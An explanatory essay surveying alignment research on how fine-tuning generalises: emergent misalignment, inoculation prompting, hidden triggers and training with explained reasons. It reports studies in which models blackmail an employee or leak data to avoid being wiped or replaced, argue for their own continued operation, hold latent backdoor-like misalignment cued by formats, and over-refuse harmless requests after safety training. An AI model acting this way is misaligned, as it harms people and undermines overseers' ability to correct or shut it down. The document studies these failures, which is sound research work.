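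Training on flawed examples other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, so copying examples is not the only kind of training that can cause this misalignment.

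Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many separate features, to search for features that became more active after the bad training. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment better than any other. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Marks and colleagues stress that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a feature the model already used to represent such characters.

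A later dataset from Betley's group mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions includes a request for an unusual answer format. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data and asked its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. A liking for Wagner is harmless, and no single answer would identify anyone, but the model had combined the answers into a description of one man. This is hard to explain without something like a character.

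### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training on insecure code causes misalignment because of what the code implies about the assistant, changing the prompt should change the effect. Two teams independently tested this with a technique they call inoculation prompting. They added an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, left the responses unchanged, and removed the instruction after training.

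In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Without an instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code when tested without the instruction. A similarly worded placebo instruction that left out the flaws did not have this effect.

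In another experiment, researchers first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then prevented learning about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, though it had not done so before the model learned about Bob. The effect was weaker in a parallel test with Alice, a character who writes in capitals. So how well an instruction prevents learning depends at least partly on what the model already expects from the character it names.

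Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether an instruction protects a model better if it strongly elicits the bad behaviour before training. They expected it to, because the demonstrations would then contain less that is new to the model. Across four tests, which covered cheating at code, flattery, biased ratings and rudeness, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The prediction failed in a fifth test, where none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet some still protected it very well. Small changes of wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

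These results support Bayes' rule more than they support the idea that a model infers a character. The biased ratings came from restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high score. An instruction to rate such reviews highly prevented much of the bias, even though the bias is not evidence of anyone's personality. Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that works for any habit. They suggest that an instruction makes the response less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

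### Misalignment that waits for a cue

A model that stops giving misaligned answers to the standard questions may still give them when the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With the same instruction, the rate for GPT-4.1 was 43%.

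A third candidate in the Bayesian example would account for this. Suppose one character is malicious in everything and has a prior of 0.05, while another is malicious only when a conversation looks like programming and has a prior of 0.001. Both write insecure code half the time, so insecure code doesn't change their relative odds. But in ordinary conversation the first gives a helpful answer 50% of the time and the second 99%. Ten helpful conversations therefore multiply the odds in favour of the second by (0.99/0.5)¹⁰, or about 926, which takes it from 50 times less likely than the first to about 18.5 times more likely.

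Inoculation can leave a similar trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every training prompt. Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler almost every time they were given the instruction, but seldom or never without it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led to models calling themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers. The models seem to have learned, in part, to respond to familiar words, since a model that had worked out what the instruction implied about the assistant should have treated its opposite differently.

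Training on the comparison set in which users requested insecure code for teaching also caused some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o models almost never did.

The effects of later training on good examples are also less certain than they first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A change of character should not depend so heavily on response length.

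### How far the effect spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the subject of a question strongly affects how maliciously a fine-tuned model answers it. If fine-tuning had replaced the assistant with a villain, the model should be malicious on every subject. They trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then asked 822 questions that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They also measured how far the original model's internal representation of each question was from the average for the training prompts. Answers tended to be less malicious the further the question was from that average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data.

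The format of the data also mattered. Changing only the format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a function that returns the same advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. By contrast, when Li and colleagues simply prompted a model to be evil, distance had no visible effect. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data, not a change of persona.

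Their evidence counts against the idea that fine-tuning creates a single new character that applies everywhere, but Marks and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say that fine-tuning leaves a distribution over characters, which the rest of the conversation narrows further. A prompt to be evil is present in every conversation, so we wouldn't expect its effect to fade with distance. They could also argue that a faulty function is weaker evidence of malice than faulty advice, because bugs are common. But their account did not predict the −0.73 or the 52.5%.

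Experiments with political opinions give mixed evidence that a model infers a character. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on defensible answers to economics questions with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste moved in the same direction. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) finds that training on liberal or conservative conversations has less effect as the subject moves away from politics, though it still affects results on a separate test of gender bias. This weakening would also be consistent with the model inferring a character, since a person's vote predicts their views on tax better than it predicts their taste in music.

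The same study trained models on documents about subjects such as factory farming. This training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not their behaviour on other tasks. The persona account offers a natural explanation, because a document about farms is evidence about farms and not, like an opinion in the assistant's own voice, about the assistant.

### Characters outside the chat window

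Developers sometimes deliberately train a model to write in a particular manner, and that manner can fade when the model is given a different kind of task. Researchers tested versions of three small open-weight models trained to be sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and so on, using a classifier to guess the character from the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.09, the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat replies. When the same models completed tasks with software tools and then sent an email, it scored between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails.

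The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may be less accurate on emails. A sarcastic assistant might also write a plain email because it is writing on a user's behalf. Still, developers who check a model's character only in conversation could miss a large change when it works as an agent.

There is also evidence of the opposite problem, in which the assistant's preferences affect text the assistant isn't writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes nearly even chances. If training had changed only the assistant's character, it would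 not have changed how the model predicted the coin flip.

### The same data with different losses

In the Bayesian example, the strength of the evidence depends only on the demonstrations. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same tasks in six ways, most of them variations on cloning, then asked the models whether they agreed with narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic statements. The results below are for a Llama model with eight billion weights, after training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of school-level maths.

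| Training method | What it adds to or changes in cloning | Shift towards the dark traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing | Clear, and the largest |
| Inoculation prompting | Some prompts request bad behaviour | Close to supervised fine-tuning |
| Direct preference optimisation | Learns only from pairs of better and worse answers | Clear |
| Conditional fine-tuning | A label marks each prompt as safe or unsafe | Reduced but not eliminated |
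| Odds ratio preference optimisation | Adds pairs of better and worse answers | Virtually none |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Penalises distance from the original model | Virtually none |

The differences between methods are only mild evidence against the persona account, because a penalty on distance limits every kind of change, including changes of character, and the methods that use pairs also learn from the worse answers. The fact that correct solutions to maths problems shifted the model towards these traits at all is stronger evidence against the account, because nothing suggests that people who solve such problems properly are more manipulative than average. Vennemeyer and colleagues found little change on tests of toxicity, truthfulness and bias, so the model's agreement with the statements may not reflect a general change in behaviour.

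### Predictions and redescriptions

The persona account can explain almost any result if one chooses the character after seeing the result. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. One could explain this by saying that the tastes suggest someone who enjoys being contrary, and that contrary people say shocking things. But if the model had become kinder, one could have said that the tastes suggest a gentle eccentric. Marks and colleagues likewise attribute odd errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model playing its character badly. That may be right, but it means that such errors can't count as evidence against the persona account.

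Some of the account's claims can be tested. Marks and colleagues predict that if developers train a model to deny knowing its hidden instructions, instead of saying that it isn't allowed to reveal them, the assistant will become more willing to lie about other things. The experiment with Bob also tested the idea, because "You are Bob" could have had no effect.

A stricter test would use the model itself to forecast the effect of fine-tuning. Researchers could put some of the demonstrations in a prompt, record how the assistant answers questions on other subjects, and then fine-tune the model on those demonstrations. Graham and colleagues made this comparison for political opinions. Reading the examples in a prompt shifted the model's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning on them, but fine-tuning shifted the answers further, to the point of endorsing political violence.

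The distance that Li and colleagues measured gives a rival forecast. The two forecasts would differ most for subjects that are far apart in meaning but linked in people, such as economics and taste in music, and for subjects that are close in meaning but unrelated in people. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that could help compare them. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to flattery. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can behave badly in very different ways, so a useful forecast would have to predict which behaviours will change. They also point out that the explanations have so far been impossible to test against one another, because the evidence for each comes from different data, models and training methods.

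## Do models generalise better when taught reasons as well as actions?

Demonstrations that tell users with chest pain to call an ambulance may only teach a model to give that advice when the word "chest" appears. Developers can try to prevent this by adding the reason, such as that pain spreading to the jaw or arm suggests a heart attack. The training loss is the same, but the model now has to predict the explanation as well as the advice, and a rule about the word "chest" doesn't help it predict the explanation.

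### Copying the policy along with the answer

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early method of this kind, which the company used to train its o1 reasoning model. Developers were already writing detailed safety policies, but used them only to decide which responses a model should copy or be rewarded for. They did not give the model the policies themselves, so it had to learn the rules from examples.

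OpenAI instead began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave this model prompts along with the relevant policy text, and the model wrote out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before each answer. A second model, also given the policies, filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers. It then trained that model with RL, using the filtering model to supply the reward.

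The demonstrator in this method reads a policy document that the clone can't see, much as the parcel company's employee reads a screen. But the policy stays the same across conversations, so the clone can memorise it. The written reasoning also refers to whichever part of the policy applies, so it records what the answer depended on.

In one example, a user used a simple cipher to ask for payment methods the police couldn't trace. The o1 model decoded the message, compared it with a policy against helping people break the law, and refused. On OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted more attempts to trick it than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policies contributed.

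### Declining the bait

At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues compared training on actions with training on explained actions more directly, while trying to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional scenarios where it worked as an autonomous agent and could protect its goals by causing harm. In one, it learned from company emails that an employee was about to wipe it and was also having an affair. Across three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it acted harmfully 22% of the time.

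Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in unfamiliar settings the model reverted to expectations from pre-training about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one sabotage scenario, for example, it misbehaved more often when it had a name other than Claude.

They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the bait, and fine-tuned the model on them. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then added an instruction to the prompt, generated new responses, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. The assistant didn't take the bait in these transcripts either, but it was more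 likely to discuss its ethical obligations. This discussion was part of the visible response, because the model's private reasoning was switched off. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one conversation, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse. The assistant never has to act on its own in this dataset, yet 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

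| Training data | Tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice-trained model also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them.

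### How much was there to copy?

The drop from 22% to 15% seems to show that copying good actions teaches little, but the filtered transcripts also contained very little that was new to the model. Kutasov and colleagues describe them as on-policy, meaning that the model was training on its own responses. Suppose it declined the bait in 78% of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests. Removing the other 22% makes each remaining response 1/0.78 times as common as before, so the divergence between the filtered responses q and the model's own responses p is

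Σ q(y | x) · log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)] = log(1/0.78) ≈ 0.25

The average loss on a transcript can fall by at most this amount, spread over about 3,000 tokens. Responses written under an extra instruction differ from the model's usual ones in many more places, so training on them changes the model more. Refusals from a better-behaved model might therefore have worked better than the filtered ones even without explanations.

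Another of the team's results fits this account. When they put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training, the rate of misbehaviour fell further. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because the instruction makes good responses more surprising and the model therefore learns more from them.

Other researchers have also found little benefit in removing bad actions from a dataset. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written transcripts of tool use made the model more likely to leak information, and that filtering the transcripts made no meaningful difference.

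The advice dataset provides evidence about whether the quality of the reasons matters. For each example, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it, answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas raised the rate of misbehaviour only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, nearly the rate before this training.

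The unrevised answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably gave reasons as well. If so, the presence of reasons can't explain the difference between 19% and 1%. The rewritten answers may have had better reasons, better advice or a more consistent character, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

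### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution before any demonstrations. They trained base models on machine-written blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays about it, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material didn't deal with blackmail. Adding more text kept helping, up to about 350 million tokens.

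The stories could narrate a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Many described difficult everyday conversations in which an AI set boundaries or coped with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the narrated thoughts were responsible, and says that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work.

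OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents in which fictional AIs chose well, with explanations of why they avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither set. They then used fine-tuning and RL on tasks such as mathematics and coding to teach all three to reason, with no safety training.

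On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. On most of the chat tests, these two scored about the same, and neither did worse than the copy trained without the documents. The three showed no clear difference on the agentic tests. The good-AI copy did better than the bad-AI copy on a blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

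Anthropic's experiment had no matching set of documents about bad behaviour, so the same effect could explain part of the fall in blackmail. An important difference, though, is that Anthropic's documents described how Claude should think, while OpenAI's described AIs in general.

The two companies also used different tests of whether the benefit lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage through RL, but their RL rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's RL rewarded reasoning and did not reward keeping any values the models had picked up. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect models from the broader misalignment that such cheating can cause.

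### One set of cheeses, two sets of values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the demonstrations fixed and changed only the reasons. The demonstrations were chats in which the assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. A person with these tastes might like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses.

The researchers trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to a belief in affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the pro-American copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

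Bayes' rule can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose that, after reading the affordability documents, a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to an assistant that values affordability, 0.01 to one that values American things and 0.69 to one with neither value. Suppose the first two would express a given cheese preference 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time. After one chat demonstrating that preference, the probabilities are about 0.78, 0.03 and 0.20. The chat makes a wider value much more likely, but affordability is still thirty times as likely as valuing American things. Both values predict the chat equally well, so only the documents could have favoured one over the other. This also fits the finding that models showed the values less strongly if they read the documents but never trained on the cheese chats.

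According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to explicitly present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, rather than just mention both in the same text.

Reasons inside the demonstrations can have a similar effect. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on responses about harassment or illegal activity, written to fit different ethical theories. The models also became safer on other subjects. The model trained on consequentialist responses, which judge actions by their results, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

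### Preparing a model to accept replacement

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a safety problem. They wrote a specification explaining why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models first on documents about the specification, then on short conversations that followed it. In the tests, each model ran a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent the replacement.

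| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row of misalignment rates gives the comparison with deliberative alignment, but it reproduces only that method's fine-tuning stage and omits the RL. Training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also worked better than training on conversations that included it. This could matter for safety because some researchers want to avoid training a model's chain of thought directly, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

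The documents' advantage shrinks as the number of conversations grows. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given level of safety, and Qwen3 needed 10 times fewer if the conversations included reasoning, or 60 times fewer if they didn't. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents. At the largest sizes, conversations with reasoning brought Qwen3's rate of misbehaviour close to zero without any documents. The test can't distinguish between models that have almost stopped misbehaving, so harder tests might still reveal a difference.

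Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, about as long as the second, divided them into detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to prevent what they call policy misuse, in which a model cites its rules to justify doing harm.

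| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The Decoder describes a model that treated its own deletion as one of the irreversible actions a rule was meant to prevent. Explaining the rule's purpose makes that interpretation harder to justify. But vague principles can also fail, and The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than telling a model to behave like an ethical human.

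### Separating the reason from the extra words

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, looked for the same effect in a much simpler behaviour. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 150 maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box. They wanted it to box its answers to every kind of question, including requests for gift ideas, but it mostly treated boxing as something to do in maths. They then added one fixed sentence to the start of every solution and trained the model again.

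| Sentence before each solution | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 45% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 63% |
| A statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 95% |

The statement about boxing worked best, but the sentence about a larger set of problems produced more than half as much improvement without mentioning boxes. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest that this sentence may lead the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. Other neutral sentences raised boxing to between 22% and 25%. So comparing demonstrations with and without reasons will overstate the effect of the reasons unless the experiment also includes demonstrations with a neutral sentence added.

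The statement about boxing is also closer to a rule than to a reason, since it doesn't say why anyone would want a box. De la Fuente and Conmy used a richer case, with questions involving animals. In one, a user asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider. In one version of the data, the assistant recommends moving the spider outside because it may be able to suffer. In a "stripped" version, the assistant gives the same advice, but the reason is to avoid mess. Models trained on the first version expressed more concern for animals when answering new questions.

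This comparison holds the advice fixed, which the Anthropic experiments don't, but a judge scored the responses by how much concern for animals they expressed. A model that learned only to talk about suffering would score higher even if its practical advice were the same as the other model's. The two datasets would be more informative if researchers measured what the models recommend when kindness to animals conflicts with convenience.

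A third experiment taught models to argue for their own continued operation. The more the training responses emphasised the assistant's personal stake, the more strongly the models resisted shutdown in new scenarios. Even the responses with that emphasis removed argued for keeping the assistant running, on grounds of convenience, so the experiment compares different kinds of reasons and doesn't test reasons against no reasons. It also shows that demonstrations with reasons can make dangerous behaviour generalise, as well as good behaviour.

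### Does this mean that cloning fails?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating the desired behaviour is not enough and that a model must learn why the behaviour makes sense. By "demonstrations" they mean examples of the right action. But their responses with explanations are demonstrations too, and the model learned from them the same way it learned from the filtered refusals, by minimising −log p. Their results therefore show that some texts are much better to clone than others, and give no reason to think that cloning itself is the obstacle.

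An explanation gives the model more evidence about which rule lies behind an action. A refusal to blackmail Kyle fits many rules, including "never mention affairs" and "obey the latest email". If the assistant adds that using private information to threaten someone is wrong even for a good cause, the response fits both of those rules poorly. Many varied refusals could also rule them out one at a time, which may be why Qwen3's results converged given enough conversations.

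Reinforcement learning (RL), like imitation, can produce broad improvement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used RL on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits. Their models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including areas outside the training scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues varied their RL environments by adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary harmful requests. The tools were no use for the task, but the model improved faster on the agentic tests.

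### The cost of another model's prose

Explanations usually come from a stronger model, so training on them can cause the damage that *MixSD* traced to unfamiliar text. de la Fuente and Conmy measured this in the models from *Model Spec Midtraining*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The original Qwen3-32B scored about 70%. The version trained on Claude's reasoning about impermanence scored 46%, and the version trained on documents first scored 57%. In similar runs, part of the drop came from questions on which the models never reached a final answer, but they also did worse on the questions they finished.

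Who wrote the reasons mattered more than what they were about. The small model Qwen3.5-4B lost more accuracy when it trained on explanations rewritten by GPT-4.1 than when it trained on explanations it had rewritten itself. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the small model's own, so a stronger teacher needn't be harmful if it writes in a similar way. But GPT-4.1's rewrites also taught the intended behaviour more strongly.

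For Qwen3-32B, the researchers avoided most of the loss in accuracy by mixing nearly 10,000 of Claude's explained responses with about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts. Accuracy recovered to 69%, and misalignment stayed at about 4%, compared with more than 40% for the original model. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same unrelated prompts didn't help. Adding Qwen's answers only after the safety training also restored accuracy, but misalignment returned to about its original level.

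That last result shows that harmless training can easily erase what a model learned from the explanations. In a separate test, de la Fuente and Conmy continued training two finished models on ordinary answers. At its worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one trained on documents first had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Reciting a reason and acting on it

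A model can learn to write good reasons without using them. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to a history class in which the teacher graded pupils' reflections on their homework. The pupils wrote that they had sought out primary sources and discovered the complexity of history, when they had used Wikipedia and hated it. The post notes that OpenAI selected chains of thought during fine-tuning but avoided grading them during RL, where the pressure to write pleasing ones would be greater.

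In the boxing experiment, the stated policy does seem to influence the action. When de la Fuente and Conmy started a model's response with the sentence about boxing, the model became more likely to box its answer. They also trained a version with no loss on the boxed answers, and it still boxed 97% of its answers outside maths. The model writes the sentence and then continues as someone who had written it would.

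Decisions about harmful requests look different. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models. A simple classifier given a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning could predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with up to 88% accuracy after adjusting for the balance of refusals and compliance. Some requests are obvious from the start, so this alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless. The researchers therefore also cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model answer many times from each point.

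In most cases, the outcome hardly varied once the model had written the first fifth of its reasoning. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought swung at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the answer. The swings that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the text, so the written reasons occasionally affect the answer.

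Ri and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on careful safety reasoning. Training on one such set of about a thousand examples made one model more willing to refuse in general and another less willing, without making either clearly better at judging when it should. A model that had learned why some requests are dangerous should have become better at telling them from harmless ones. After training, Qwen3-8B complied with 41% of harmful requests, down from 87%, but it also refused 46% of harmless ones, up from 6%. GPT-OSS-20B complied with far more harmful requests than before and refused far fewer harmless ones.

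Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found a similar gap after training six small models on the safety reasoning of seven larger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style, but some of their responses were still unsafe after that reasoning. The unsafe responses tended to be closer to what the model would have written before the training. When the researchers sampled eight responses and chose the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's, successful attacks fell by about 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, though general accuracy also fell somewhat. The training had therefore added a new style of reasoning without fully replacing the models' earlier behaviour.

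These studies cover refusals by small and medium-sized models, and they test whether reasons help while a model is answering. Reasons could also help during training by changing which rule the model learns, even if the model later decides before writing anything. The Anthropic experiments measured whether the model misbehaved when tempted, so the improvement can't be only a change in how it talks. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution blackmailed less often. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so some of what they had learned remained information about a character called Claude.

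Researchers have also directly trained models to make their explanations and behaviour agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests that a model trained to follow its own stated rules may do so on the training prompts but not on new ones. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain some of their behaviour could also explain behaviour they learned from other training, without having seen explanations of it. Accurate explanations would help people predict a model's behaviour, but the model's reasons could still be bad.

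Changing the facts that a reason mentions would show more directly whether the model acts on it. After training on the advice dataset, the model faced deletion by Kyle. It considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative, and decided to comply because the company's leaders had approved the wipe. An experimenter could rewrite the emails so that Kyle was acting alone and against the leaders' orders. A model that acts on its stated reason should still refuse to blackmail him, but it should report him to the leaders. If it complies just as readily and again praises legitimate oversight, it has learned to state the reason and to comply whether or not the reason applies.

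## Does copying a stronger model pass on its abilities or only its style?

A model that praises oversight without acting on it has copied only how its demonstrator talks. Researchers met a similar problem in 2023, when developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry began to expect closed models to lose their advantage soon. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own copies.

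### Copies of ChatGPT

Researchers collected publicly shared ChatGPT answers, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion weights) on up to 150 million tokens of this text. About seventy crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

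On tests with known answers, however, the copies did no better than their base models at exam questions, programming or factual recall, and more imitation data didn't help. For comparison, Gudibande and colleagues trained other models on 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT had written to resemble the Natural Questions test. ChatGPT scored 31 on that test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
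|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow data closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT. Some of these changes may reflect answer format, because the test counts only exact matches and chat training encourages long replies. The test also rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do.

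A larger base model helped much more than extra imitation data. Ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 soon levelled off as imitation data grew, but both the ratings and the test scores kept rising with the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded, as Schulman had, that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has.

The copies' style, by contrast, kept getting closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

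Some of what the copies learned was useful. They wrote less toxic text as the imitation data grew, because they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that alignment mostly teaches style. Under its "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

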